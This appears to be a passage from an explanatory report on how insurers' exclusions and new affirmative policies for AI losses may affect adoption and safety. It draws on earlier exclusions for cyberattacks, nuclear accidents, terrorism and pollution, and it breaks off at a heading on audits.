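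Adoption has kept rising. Jia and colleagues cite a finding by the consulting firm McKinsey that the share of organisations using generative AI in at least one part of their business rose from 33 percent in 2023 to 71 percent in 2025. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced models grew by more than 300 percent in 2025. *AI governance isn't keeping pace with AI adoption, AXA XL warns* (Recamara, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten organisations used some kind of AI by September 2026, and that most of them had not built the governance to match.

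But most of these figures predate ISO's exclusions, which insurers could first use in January 2026. CSIS accepts that current policies generally cover AI and expects problems to begin with the next renewals. Adoption figures for 2027 will test its argument much better, if someone also finds out which companies have an exclusion and know about it.

### Who pays when the AI is wrong

Suppose the letter-writing firm pays a large developer $2,000 a month to use its model. One letter tells a patient to take ten times the right dose, and a court orders the firm to pay her $2 million. The firm thinks the model was at fault and wants the developer to pay.

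The firm probably won't recover much from the AI developer. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms. The firm could therefore recover at most $24,000. Without an exclusion, its insurer would have paid the $2 million, less the deductible. An exclusion leaves the firm to pay at least $1,976,000 itself, and a ten-person firm would probably close before it paid that much.

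Intellectual property is an exception, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to cover business customers against claims that their AI's output infringes someone's rights. An advertising agency that loses its insurance may therefore still have a rich company to cover the claim if a photographer sues. These promises don't cover injury, defamation, discrimination or fraud. But a developer's limit on its liability binds only the firm that agreed to it, so an injured patient could sue the developer directly. She would have to show that the model, and not just the firm's use of it, was to blame.

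A national hospital chain that wrote its own letters with the same model would be in a better position. According to CSIS, there are so few developers that even very large companies accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, so the chain might have to accept the same limit. But it could pay $2 million out of its reserves, and it might own a captive, an insurance company set up to cover its parent. It also writes enough letters to predict roughly how many will go wrong each year. The small firm might go ten years without a serious mistake and then be ruined by one.

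Small firms are also less likely to buy back the cover they lose. Jia and colleagues found that fewer than 40 percent of firms with up to 20 employees would pay at least 10 percent more for generative AI cover, compared with over 70 percent of medium and large firms. They suggest this is because small firms have tighter budgets and see less risk. Some of the cover on sale wouldn't help them anyway. In 2024, the insurer AXA XL introduced an addition to cyber policies that covers companies with their own generative models but not those that use services such as ChatGPT.

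Riedenstein, who thinks insurers' retreat could encourage clearer safety standards, reports a similar worry about Europe. Kai Zenner, an aide in the European Parliament, warned that small European companies, which mostly use AI built by others, could lose out if insurers take the lead on AI safety. If he is right, exclusions would favour large companies. That could harm competition without making AI less safe, since a large hospital chain may well check its letters more carefully than a ten-person firm does.

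### Would less AI mean less harm?

Slower adoption would prevent some harm from AI, because a system can't hurt anyone if nobody uses it. But if a hospital doesn't use AI to write discharge letters, people have to write them, and they make mistakes too.

Suppose 100 firms use AI to write letters. Half are cautious and make 4 harmful errors a year each, and half are careless and make 16, for a total of 1,000. When a firm gives up AI, its staff write the letters and make 6 harmful errors a year. Now 20 firms stop using AI because of exclusions:

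| Who stops | Errors by AI | Errors by staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10 cautious and 10 careless firms | 800 | 120 | 920 |
| 20 careless firms | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| 20 cautious firms | 920 | 120 | 1,040 |
| 20 cautious firms, which lose their customers to careless ones | 1,240 | 0 | 1,240 |

If cautious and careless firms stop using AI in equal numbers, errors fall by 8 percent, much less than the 20 percent drop in AI use. If only cautious firms stop, errors rise, because those firms' AI was better than their staff. The last row is the worst because the cautious firms close and a careless competitor takes over their hospitals.

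Some AI is used mainly to prevent harm. Many companies, for example, have security software that uses AI to detect intruders. Fehling and colleagues warn that if the software misses an attack, a broad exclusion could cancel the company's cyber cover. A company that switched the software off to keep its cover would be easier to hack.

#### Which companies would stop

There are no data on which companies give up AI after an exclusion, but there is reason to fear that the cautious ones would stop using it first. Careful companies are more likely to read their policies and discover the exclusion. Shavell's work on judgment-proof companies suggests that a company with few assets has little reason to stop even if it knows about the exclusion, because it could never pay for a large loss anyway.

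The Texas bond rule tended to drive out oil producers with poor records because it made producers find an insurer, which could charge the risky ones more. A hospital that demands proof of AI cover would put similar pressure on the letter-writing firms, since careless firms would struggle to pass insurers' tests that cautious ones could meet. This works only if some insurers keep selling AI cover and check how careful their customers are. If every insurer excludes AI, even cautious firms can't provide the proof the hospital demands. Careless firms can also carry on without cover if nobody demands proof.

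#### What companies learn by using AI

Slower adoption could also mean that companies and developers learn less about how AI fails. They can't learn all of this from older fields such as cybersecurity. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, studied 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026. She told Hinton that no standard cyber control would have helped in about 92 percent of them. For example, checking a user's identity doesn't stop a chatbot from making up a drug dose.

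AIUC has tried to measure whether AI is getting more reliable as people use it more. It built one index of AI incidents from public reports, lawsuits and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and another of AI use from figures for users, messages, computing and business spending. Trout and colleagues report that incidents grew by about 100 percent a year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by over 80 percent in total. The fall remained when they left out any one source of data.

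This fits the idea that experience leads to better safeguards, but doesn't prove it. Developers also improved their models in ways that had little to do with customers' mistakes. The index covers only three years, counts some harms that the companies prevented as well as harms that happened, and gives a false refund promise the same weight as a death. Incidents per use also matter less to the public than total incidents, which nearly quadrupled.

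If AI use grows by 350 percent a year, a one-time cut of 20 percent from exclusions would set it back by less than two months. A delay that short would deprive developers of very little experience, but it would also protect few people for long. The effect would matter more if growth slowed, or in a field like medicine, where exclusions might keep AI out for years.

A company can also learn a lot from limited use. If the letter-writing firm tries its system on 500 patients and has a doctor check each letter, it will find many of the common faults before they hurt anyone. Other companies learn little from wide use if nobody reports what went wrong, and Trout and colleagues note that businesses have reason to hide AI failures to protect their reputations.

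Lower adoption would also reduce developers' revenue from businesses. Some of that revenue pays for safeguards and some for building more capable models, so losing it might delay both the protections against very large harms and the models that could cause them.

### China's plan to insure more AI

China's government wants insurance to speed up the use of AI. On March 2, 2026, four of its agencies, including the science ministry and the financial regulator, issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology. According to CSIS, the guidelines prioritise AI along with fields such as computer chips and nuclear fusion. They call for specialised insurance products and a national system of reserves to support them, starting with pilots in three regions, including the area around Beijing. PICC, a state-controlled insurer, already sells cover for companies whose AI-generated content infringes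 intellectual property, misuses someone's likeness or damages a reputation.

CSIS presents the plan as a Chinese advantage, citing a reported 44 percent rise in technology insurance premiums in 2025, about six times the industry's overall growth. But that rise came before the guidelines and includes insurance for many technologies besides AI. Chinese businesses were also already keen on AI. In the Geneva Association's survey a year earlier, 66 percent of Chinese respondents called generative AI very useful in their daily work, as did 68 percent of American respondents, whose government had no such plan.

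The premium figures are even weaker evidence about safety, because premiums rise with sales whether or not the customers are careful. The effect on safety depends on how insurers use the state's support. China could end up with both more AI and fewer accidents per use if insurers test their customers' systems and charge careless companies more. But if the support lets them sell cheap cover to any company that asks, the plan could repeat the mistake of Michigan's flat-fee fund for fuel tanks.

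## What happened when insurers excluded earlier risks?

China's plan is too new to have results, but insurers have excluded large risks before. They removed reactor accidents, pollution, terrorism and cyberattacks from ordinary business policies, and each time someone eventually sold or guaranteed replacement cover for at least part of the excluded risk. Some customers waited years for it, and the largest losses often stayed uninsured. Safety improved most clearly where the law required companies to buy the replacement cover and the insurer could check what it was insuring.

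### NotPetya and the war exclusion

On June 27, 2017, malicious software called NotPetya infected about 10,000 computers at Merck, an American drug company, within 90 seconds. It eventually reached more than 40,000 and shut down some of Merck's production. The attackers had broken into a Ukrainian software firm and hidden their code in updates to its accounting program, which companies in Ukraine used to send tax data to the government. Merck's server in Ukraine downloaded the updates automatically.

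Merck claimed on 26 "all risks" property policies, which pay for damage from any cause they don't exclude. Together they provided up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. The policies expressly covered "corruption of any computer data". But they excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, without specifying whether a cyberattack could count. The insurers' consultant concluded that the attackers were very likely working for Russia, and most of the insurers refused to pay.

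Several insurers settled during the litigation. The eight that did not, with about $699 million at stake, lost in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2023). They had argued that the word "hostile" in the exclusion covers anything a government does out of ill will. The judges ruled that courts must read exclusions narrowly and that this one required military action. The trial judge had also said that insurers knew cyberattacks were becoming more common and "did nothing to change the language".

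The insurers appealed again but settled confidentially with Merck in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The food company Mondelez had already settled a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich, over a $100 million claim, according to The Record's *Merck settles with insurers who denied $700 million NotPetya claim*.

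Merck's victory could help a company whose policy doesn't mention AI. If the insurer tries to apply an older exclusion to a chatbot's mistake, the company can point to the New Jersey judges' narrow reading of the war exclusion. The decision would help much less against ISO's or Berkley's clauses, which name AI. The Appellate Division also discussed a 2022 case in which New Jersey's highest court enforced an exclusion for any claim "in any way connected with" a company's activities in certain New York counties. A worker there had been hurt using a machine that the company supplied and maintained. An AI exclusion worded "in any way involving" looks more like that clause than like the war exclusion.

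### How silent cyber ended

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that regulates insurers, had started to worry about silent cyber cover before NotPetya. It reviewed the industry in 2015 and 2016 and issued its instructions in July 2017, within weeks of the attack. *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017) told insurers to find the cyber losses they might be covering by accident and reduce that exposure. They could charge for the risk and cover it explicitly, exclude it, or cap it. An insurer could also include cyber cover for free if its board had confirmed that someone had properly assessed the possible losses.

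The regulator wanted insurers to stay solvent and customers to know what they had bought. It didn't ask whether either choice would make customers protect their computers better.

Insurers moved slowly. A 2018 survey by the regulator found that they still had work to do, which they blamed on "challenging market conditions" and pressure from brokers, according to Intelligent Insurer's *PRA sets out plans for regulating 'silent cyber' in 2019* (2019). An insurer that adds a cyber exclusion alone risks losing customers, because brokers can move them to one that still covers cyber losses at no extra charge.

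Lloyd's solved this by applying one rule to its whole market. In July 2019, it required every policy either to exclude cyber losses or to cover them expressly, starting with property policies from January 2020 (Lloyd's, 2019). Liability policies and reinsurance were to follow in 2020 and 2021. The rule applied to accidents, such as lost data, as well as to attacks.

Lloyd's was neutral in principle between excluding cyber risks and covering them, but excluding them was easier. The Lloyd's Market Association's *The Challenges of Affirmative Cyber Language* (December 2019) noted that insurers could already copy several model exclusions into their policies, some of which gave back part of the cover they removed. It also described "significant difficulties" in writing clauses that granted cyber cover. An underwriter with a renewal due in January would naturally use an existing exclusion. A regulator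 that ordered insurers to end silent AI coverage today could expect them to choose exclusions too, at least until someone drafts good standard wording for AI cover.

Customers who lost silent cyber cover could at least buy separate cyber policies, which insurers had sold for years. Those policies grew out of a 2002 California law that made companies tell people when their personal data had been exposed. People who received the notices sued, and companies wanted insurance for the lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, cite a 2015 estimate that breached companies spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on sending the notices. Insurers later added cover for ransomware, regulatory investigations and other losses.

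In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham put the American cyber insurance market at $16.5 billion and expect AI insurance to grow the same way. They may be right, but that growth could be slow, since CSIS estimates that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature.

Cyber insurance also never replaced all the cover that insurers had excluded. Most cyber policies still have small limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe, according to Trout, so a company of Merck's size would probably struggle to buy $1.75 billion of cyber cover. The Record reports that in 2022 Lloyd's told its underwriters to exclude state-backed attacks that are linked to war or that badly impair a country's ability to function. Insurers have asked governments to cover the worst cyber losses but have not yet had a clear answer. Another attack on the scale of NotPetya could therefore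 leave many companies with less insurance than Merck had in 2017.

### Did cyber policies improve security?

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to get more companies to buy cyber insurance. It hoped that insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. It also hoped that insurers would update their requirements every year, whereas governments could take years to write a single rule.

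Schwarcz, a professor of insurance law, and Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argue that this mostly didn't happen. They found that most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. A clinic that spends an extra $50,000 a year on security may therefore pay the same premium as a clinic of the same size that doesn't.

Cyber insurers usually asked about security through long questionnaires. But a clinic can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication and still have a dozen old accounts without it, any of which could let a hacker in. An inspection would find those accounts. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that many insurers kept using questionnaires because brokers and clients wanted the process quick and unobtrusive. An insurer that required inspections would have lost business to competitors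 that didn't.

Their most troubling evidence is about the lawyers whom insurers commonly supply to oversee the investigation after a breach. These lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record or share which safeguards were missing, since a plaintiff could use the answer in court. Trout, who is much more hopeful about insurance, accepts this criticism and writes that lawyers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from telling the hacked company what they found. The clinic may then never learn which account the hacker used, and the insurer may lack the data to tell its other customers what to fix.

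An exclusion would remove the insurer's lawyers, but an uninsured company that fears a lawsuit has the same reason to avoid recording its failures, and it can hire its own lawyer to help.

Ransomware then exposed how little insurers knew. In 2019 and 2020, claims rose so sharply and unexpectedly that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Trout reports that insurers have since improved. He says they now scan customers' systems, with some help from cloud providers, and broadly agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that detects intruders on individual machines. This supports Riedenstein's claim that nervous insurers helped make such precautions routine.

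Some of the disagreement is about timing, because insurers may have done little before the ransomware losses and much more afterwards. But Schwarcz and Wolff still called questionnaires the industry standard in 2025, so the two sides also disagree about how much insurers have changed. CSIS takes both views in one paper, crediting cyber insurers with determining what corporate security looked like in practice but criticizing them for never building the means to verify it.

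#### What the loss figures can show

Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, relies partly on cyber insurers' loss ratios, which are claims as a share of premiums. The ratio was 32.4 percent in 2017, lower than in previous years, even though NotPetya alone caused about $3 billion of insured losses that year. He concludes that insurers had priced in such attacks. But Merck's NotPetya claim was on property policies, so it doesn't appear in the cyber figures. The 2017 ratio may have been low only because cyber insurers were lucky that such claims fell on other policies.

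The ratio rose steeply in 2020 and 2021 and has since come back down. Trout blames the rise on the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation if Schwarcz and Wolff are right that ransomware claims had already begun to surge in 2019.

A good loss ratio also doesn't mean that customers are secure. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays $70 million in claims has a loss ratio of 70 percent. If it doubles its prices and its customers suffer the same attacks, the ratio falls to 35 percent. Trout says that premiums have since come back down, which is more encouraging. But insurers had meanwhile added many exclusions and sublimits to their policies, so they would pay less for the same attacks.

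Neither side offers a count of breaches at similar companies with and without cyber insurance, which anyone would need to settle the argument. It seems that insurers spread a few basic precautions, rather late, and that nobody knows how many attacks this prevented.

Schwarcz and Wolff think the hope placed in insurers also delayed the government's own collection of data on cyber incidents. Congress didn't pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report these incidents until 2022, a decade after the Washington meeting. They believe the government could have started collecting the data twenty years earlier if officials hadn't expected the private sector to do it. AI regulators would at least avoid that mistake if insurers excluded AI risks, since nobody can expect insurers to study losses they refuse to cover.

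### Nuclear power

When the United States opened nuclear power to private companies in the 1950s, no insurer wanted to cover a reactor accident alone, and most electric utilities wouldn't invest without insurance. Insurers excluded nuclear accidents from ordinary policies because one release of radiation could bring claims for every house, shop and farm for miles. American homeowners' policies still exclude nuclear accidents.

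The replacement came quickly because Congress arranged it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to carry insurance and promised public money for losses above it. It also channelled liability to the operator, so accident victims wouldn't have to work out whether the builder, a valve supplier or the utility was to blame. In return, insurers pooled their money to cover the reactors. The country's first full-scale nuclear power plant began operating that year.

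American Nuclear Insurers, which runs the pool, insures only nuclear risks, employs nuclear engineers and inspects plants regularly. Cyber insurers mostly didn't do the equivalent. It also gives each plant an engineering rating that can add a surcharge to the plant's premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with the industry's largely private safety index, so the inspectors seem to be measuring safety.

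Serious incidents at American reactors have since fallen by more than 90 percent, while each plant produces more electricity. Trout gives insurers much of the credit. But the pool had been insuring reactors for two decades when one at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. The federal regulator then tightened its rules, and the utilities founded an institute to inspect one another. Either change could account for much of the improvement, and the insurers' share is unknown.

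The pool covers only the first part of a disaster's cost. Adjusted for inflation, its maximum cover is no higher than it was in 1957. Since 1975 the law has made every reactor owner contribute if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than the insurance pays. A utility in Georgia therefore has a financial stake in how well a utility in Illinois trains its operators, an incentive that ordinary insurance doesn't provide.

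(Some researchers want to copy parts of this scheme for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models.)

### Terrorism

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. They kept doing so even after earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks then cost insurers $32.5 billion, out of about $80 billion in total damage. This was the costliest event in the history of insurance at the time, and premiums had accounted for almost none of it.

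Insurers and their reinsurers rushed to exclude terrorism or charge far more to cover it. Chicago's O'Hare airport paid over 275 times as much as before for each dollar of cover, according to Trout.

The terrorism exclusions that followed the September 11 attacks are the best historical support for the idea that exclusions can stop business activity. Banks often wouldn't lend to a construction project without terrorism cover, and Trout writes that major projects and commercial aviation "ground to a halt". The lack of insurance wasn't the only cause. The government had also closed American airspace for several days, many passengers were afraid to fly, and the economy was already in recession. But the shortage of cover was real, because governments had to insure airlines.

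Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002, 14 months after the attacks. The act required insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, who could decline it. In exchange, the government agreed to pay most of an insurer's losses above a deductible after a large attack, initially 90 percent. Cover became available again, and Congress has renewed the programme several times.

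There is little reason to think that withdrawing terrorism cover or restoring it prevented an attack. The owner of an office tower can hire guards and install barriers, but terrorists may attack the tower next door instead. These precautions also might not lower the owner's premium. Trout found evidence that insurers charge different industries different prices for terrorism cover, but much less evidence that they reward individual precautions. Reinforced cockpit doors and stricter airport screening, which came from government, probably did more to prevent attacks.

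The timing matters more for AI. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover all at once, after a disaster, when their customers most needed it. Trout and colleagues fear the same could happen with AI, and estimate that a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of output if it set off a slump and insurers suddenly stopped covering AI. If that danger is serious, it counts in favour of today's exclusions, because they are arriving gradually, as policies come up for renewal, and before any such disaster. This gives companies and governments some warning that they need replacement cover.

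### Pollution

Insurers took much longer to exclude pollution. Until about 1970, American general liability policies usually didn't mention it. Over the next few years, insurers excluded pollution unless it was "sudden and accidental", such as a leak from a burst tank. Courts then disagreed for years over whether "sudden" meant fast or merely unexpected.

Meanwhile, the cost of cleaning up old pollution was growing. The 1980 federal law known as Superfund made companies pay to clean up waste they had dumped decades before, even if the dumping had been legal. Suppose a company buried drums of solvent in 1965, and in 1982 the neighbours found the solvent in their wells. Policies in the 1960s commonly covered harm that occurred while they were in force, no matter when the claim was made. The company could therefore look for its 1965 policy and claim millions of dollars from an insurer that had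 not considered such costs when it set the price.

In the mid-1980s insurers dropped the exception for sudden accidents and adopted what became known as the "absolute" pollution exclusion, a term the industry now also uses for Berkley's AI clause. The exclusion defined a pollutant as almost any irritant or contaminant, and insurers used it to contest claims over incidents that few people would call pollution. In 1997 the Illinois Supreme Court refused to apply it to claims by people who had breathed carbon monoxide from a broken furnace, and limited it to traditional environmental pollution. Courts in other states read the same words literally. A company whose policy excludes any "machine-based system" can probably expect similar disputes, with outcomes that depend on which state it is in.

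Companies struggled at first to replace the excluded cover. Insurers had begun to sell separate environmental policies in the 1970s, but most stopped during the liability insurance crisis of the mid-1980s, and the market recovered only gradually. This scarcity is one reason states set up flat-fee funds for petrol stations' fuel tanks.

Trout concludes from that crisis that insurers need liability law to change slowly enough for them to price the risk, and that they struggle with harm that takes decades to appear. Insurers covering AI face the first problem, since courts are still deciding who is liable for what. They mostly avoid the second, because most harm from AI appears sooner. For example, a customer usually notices a false refund promise within weeks. Some harm can take much longer to appear, such as when software misses early tumours on scans.

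#### Did companies pollute less?

An exclusion adopted in 1986 couldn't do anything about drums already in the ground. It may have made companies more careful with new waste, but Superfund and other environmental laws tightened in the same years, so it would be very hard to separate their effects.

Research on companies that buy environmental insurance has given mixed results. Trout concludes from it that insurance can increase small, frequent pollution, or reduce it only slightly, but reduces catastrophic pollution such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. This makes sense because insurers have more reason to prevent expensive losses.

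However, the evidence for this claim is weaker than it sounds. Two of the four works he cites for the half about catastrophes are the fuel-tank papers by Yin and colleagues, and fuel-tank leaks were too common to count as rare disasters. The papers' estimates imply that a typical leak cost over $130,000 to clean up. The results for tanks may have had less to do with the size of the loss than with how easily an insurer could tell a good tank from a bad one.

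### What went with better safety

| Risk | What insurers excluded | What replaced it, and when | Safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Cyber losses in property and other ordinary policies, mainly from 2020 | Separate policies, already on sale; the largest state-backed attacks often have no cover | Some precautions became routine; effect on breaches unknown |
| Nuclear | Reactor accidents, from the 1950s | An insurers' pool and public money, in 1957 | Serious incidents fell by over 90 percent, with stricter regulation |
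| Terrorism | Attacks, after September 2001 | Insurance backed by the government, in late 2002 | No clear effect |
| Pollution | Gradual pollution from the early 1970s, nearly all of it from the mid-1980s | Separate policies, scarce until after the 1980s; state funds for fuel tanks | Fewer tank leaks where premiums tracked risk; otherwise unclear |

None of this proves that an exclusion, or the cover that replaced it, made anyone safer. In every case the government was changing the rules at about the same time. Technology was changing too. Multi-factor authentication, for example, became cheaper and easier while cyber insurers were starting to require it, so many companies would have adopted it anyway. An exclusion also usually applied to a whole industry at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The fuel-tank study compared neighbouring states, but it had no group of stations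 without insurance.

Still, the law required cover in the cases with the best safety records, nuclear power and Michigan's petrol stations, so a careless owner couldn't respond to a high premium by going uninsured. Companies had no general duty to buy cyber insurance, and building owners could turn down terrorism cover.

Nuclear insurers also had only about a hundred reactors to insure, so they could afford to inspect each one closely. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. If an insurer spread that much coverage over 1,000 customers, inspecting them at even $2,000 each would cost $2 million.

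Having few customers can't be essential, though, because Michigan had thousands of petrol stations and their leaks still fell. Private insurers there could set a tank's premium largely from its records, without sending an engineer to every site. Cyber insurers had no similar way to judge risk until they learned to scan customers' systems from outside, and even a scan won't show whether employees fall for fake emails.

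Who owns the insurer may also matter. Trout notes that most of the success stories involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. One is a second nuclear insurer, which covers some of the plants' other risks. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so they have reason to accept inspections and complain about reckless members. But companies willing to join a mutual may already be unusually careful.

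The businesses now receiving AI exclusions are as numerous as petrol stations, and no general law requires them to replace the lost cover. Insurers also can't judge these businesses' AI by when it was made. These businesses are most like the companies that lost silent cyber cover in 2020, except that those companies could buy cyber insurance in an established market.

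## Would explicit AI insurance do better than exclusions?

Companies that lose cover for AI losses can already buy some of it back, though the market is small and young. Explicit cover can do more for safety than an exclusion if the insurer charges riskier customers more and checks their safeguards. Some of the new policies seem to work this way. Others mainly confirm that a company's old cover still applies when AI is involved, which helps people get compensated but gives the company little reason to take more care.

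### What the sellers promise

In theory, affirmative AI coverage makes clear to both sides what the policy pays for, and lets the insurer price AI risks separately and require safeguards before agreeing to cover a developer. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe how this could spread good practice. After Microsoft promised in late 2023 to cover customers against copyright claims, OpenAI, Adobe and others followed within months because customers had come to expect it. A small developer doesn't have enough money to make such a promise credible, so it buys insurance, and to get it must adopt the safeguards the insurer requires.

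Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, which sells AI insurance, and Trout was consulting for it. Kvist told Fortune (2025) that he expects a $500 billion market for insuring AI agents.

Their argument depends on the insurer requiring safeguards. An insurer can write "this policy covers AI" without asking a customer anything, and that policy would differ from silent coverage only in making clear that AI is covered.

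### Insuring a model's accuracy

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold cover for AI performance since 2018 and now calls it aiSure. It pays when a model misses an agreed target. Munich Re gives the example of a bank that wants to replace its property valuers with an AI model but fears the model will overvalue homes and lead the bank to lend too much.

The process has four steps, going by Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* and The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*:

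1. Munich Re examines how the bank built the model and looks for weaknesses such as unrepresentative training data.
2. It uses the model's past results to estimate how often the model will underperform, and sets the premium accordingly.
3. The two sides write a target into the policy, for example that each valuation will be within 10 percent of the eventual sale price.
4. They compare the model's output with what happens, and the insurer pays for losses when the model misses the target.

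If the model values a house at $500,000 and it sells for $430,000, the valuation is 16 percent too high and the bank can claim.

Munich Re sells versions of explicit AI insurance for developers that guarantee their product to customers, for companies that use AI themselves, and for lawsuits over matters such as discrimination. The insurer Mosaic sells the version for developers.

Munich Re gets unusually good information because it requires past results. This cover is the closest of the AI insurance products to the fuel-tank policies whose prices depended on a tank's age and material. But it needs a right answer to compare the output with and a record of earlier answers, and a new agent that negotiates contracts doesn't have either. Munich Re says the cover suits frequent errors that each cost little.

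The cover could also make customers less careful. Munich Re markets it to developers by saying that an insured guarantee shortens sales, and asks "why perform lengthy POCs when the outcome is insured?" In a POC, or proof of concept, the customer tests the product on its own work. A bank that skips this test relies entirely on the insurer's review, which may miss a fault that appears only with that bank's houses.

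### Insuring against claims

Liability policies pay when somebody else blames the company for what its AI did. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* lists coverage for financial loss from AI errors, defamation and leaked secrets in AI output, mistakes by agents, privacy failures, damaged property and investigations by regulators. Each type of coverage requires a claim or an investigation, so a company would probably get nothing if its agent deleted the company's own records. Armilla (2026) includes an independent certification of the AI system with each policy.

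Testudo started selling a policy in January 2026 to medium and large companies that use generative AI. According to CSIS, the policy covers lawsuits and is "claims-made", which means it covers only claims made while it is in force.

AIUC sells cover only to companies whose AI agents pass an audit against AIUC-1, a standard that AIUC wrote. In February 2026 the voice-software company ElevenLabs became the first to have such a policy. ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. It also says companies can now insure against, for example, an agent giving a customer wrong information. Its announcement doesn't include the policy's limit, price or exclusions.

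### Adding AI to an ordinary policy

The insurance provider CFC (2026) announced in June that it would add explicit AI coverage to seven of its existing policies, including errors-and-omissions, media, management liability and cyber. Nick Line, its chief underwriting officer, called AI "an accelerant of existing risk", which is a reason to leave it in the policies that already cover those risks. CFC (2026) says its Canadian media policy still covers defamation and copyright claims when AI was used to make the content. McGee (2026), in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, reports that the insurer Beazley took a similar step earlier.

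CFC benefits if brokers prefer its policies to those with exclusions. Its announcement doesn't mention requiring new safeguards or charging separately for AI. If CFC does neither, a careless customer has no more reason to be careful than it had under silent coverage. According to CSIS, Beazley's underwriters do ask structured questions about how a customer governs its AI before they offer cover.

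The terms below come from CSIS, The Royal Gazette, Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* and the sellers themselves. The figure for Testudo's limit is less certain because it comes from an anonymous website about AI insurance.

| Product | Pays when | Highest limit | Main condition | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure, sold by Mosaic | The model misses its target | €15 million | Past results to check the target against | Outages, data breaches, negligent deployment |
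| Armilla | Someone makes a claim over an AI error, output or action | $25 million in total, $5 million per model | Technical review of each system | Probably the company's own losses |
| Testudo | Someone sues over generative AI | $9.25 million | Not announced | Losses that lead to no claim |
| AIUC | An insured agent causes a covered loss | $50 million | AIUC-1 audit and quarterly tests | Not announced |
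| CFC's AI wording | The ordinary policy would pay | The policy's usual limit | None announced | Whatever the policy already excludes |

### One wrong order

Suppose a software company sells factories an AI agent that orders spare parts. The company guarantees that at least 99 percent of the orders in each quarter will be right, and promises to pay for errors beyond the allowed 1 percent. A performance policy backs this guarantee. The company also has an errors-and-omissions policy with wording like CFC's and a deductible of $25,000 per claim.

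In the spring, the agent places 10,000 orders and gets 60 wrong. One order for the wrong valve shuts a factory for two days and costs it $600,000. The agent was right 99.4 percent of the time, so the performance policy pays nothing. If the company is legally liable for the mistake, the errors-and-omissions policy pays $575,000.

In the summer, the agent gets 300 orders wrong, spread evenly over 100 factories. Each error costs $500, so each factory loses $1,500. The company owes $100,000 under its guarantee for the 200 errors beyond the permitted 100, and the performance policy pays this. The errors-and-omissions policy probably pays nothing, because each factory's claim is far below the deductible. Counting all the claims as one might not help either. Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers* points out that technology errors-and-omissions policies typically exclude liability that a company takes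 on by contract, such as this guarantee. (Armilla sells cover for that gap.)

| | Performance policy | Errors-and-omissions policy |
|---|---|---|
| Spring: one $600,000 error | $0 | $575,000 |
| Summer: 300 errors of $500 | $100,000 | Probably $0 |

The result would differ if the guarantee applied to each order, as in the mortgage example.

The two insurers also have reason to want different safeguards. The performance insurer saves money if the agent makes fewer mistakes overall, while the liability insurer saves more if a person approves the few orders that could shut a factory. A company with only the performance policy might therefore get a more accurate agent that still makes an occasional disastrous mistake.

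### Is the wording clearer?

Explicit cover settles whether AI is included, but often leaves unclear which AI mistakes are covered. Armilla says on its website that its policy covers claims over an agent's incorrect decisions. But in its own example of a purchasing agent that places orders with the wrong suppliers, the policy applies after the agent falls below an agreed measure of accuracy. If the spare-parts agent had a policy like that, it's unclear whether the single valve order would be covered. Armilla's policy now sounds broader than the one the Financial Times described, which paid when a bot performed worse than expected, and Armilla has called it "all risks" since January 2026, but a buyer would need to read the contract to know which mistakes it covers.

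aiSure's targets are precise, but Munich Re's mortgage example introduces a harder test. There, it pays if the AI makes a mistake "that a human valuer would not have made". The bank's professional indemnity policy already covered it for overvaluation, so the rule presumably separates the new risk from the old one. But it raises much the same question as the collapsed scaffold, about what a person would have done without AI.

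Trout and colleagues recommend that explicit AI cover exclude failures of the underlying model. They count hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up, among those failures, so the exclusion could remove much of what explicit cover offers. A retailer might find that its AI insurance doesn't cover an invented refund policy, the mistake it most wanted to insure against. Trout and colleagues accept that without good technical logs, the exclusion would just move the dispute from the contract to the claim.

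They also warn that each seller defines its terms differently, which makes policies hard to compare and will make courts take longer to settle what the terms mean. They want ISO and the Lloyd's Market Association to publish standard wording for AI cover. So far, both have done more to standardise exclusions than cover.

### Do the audits measure safety or paperwork?

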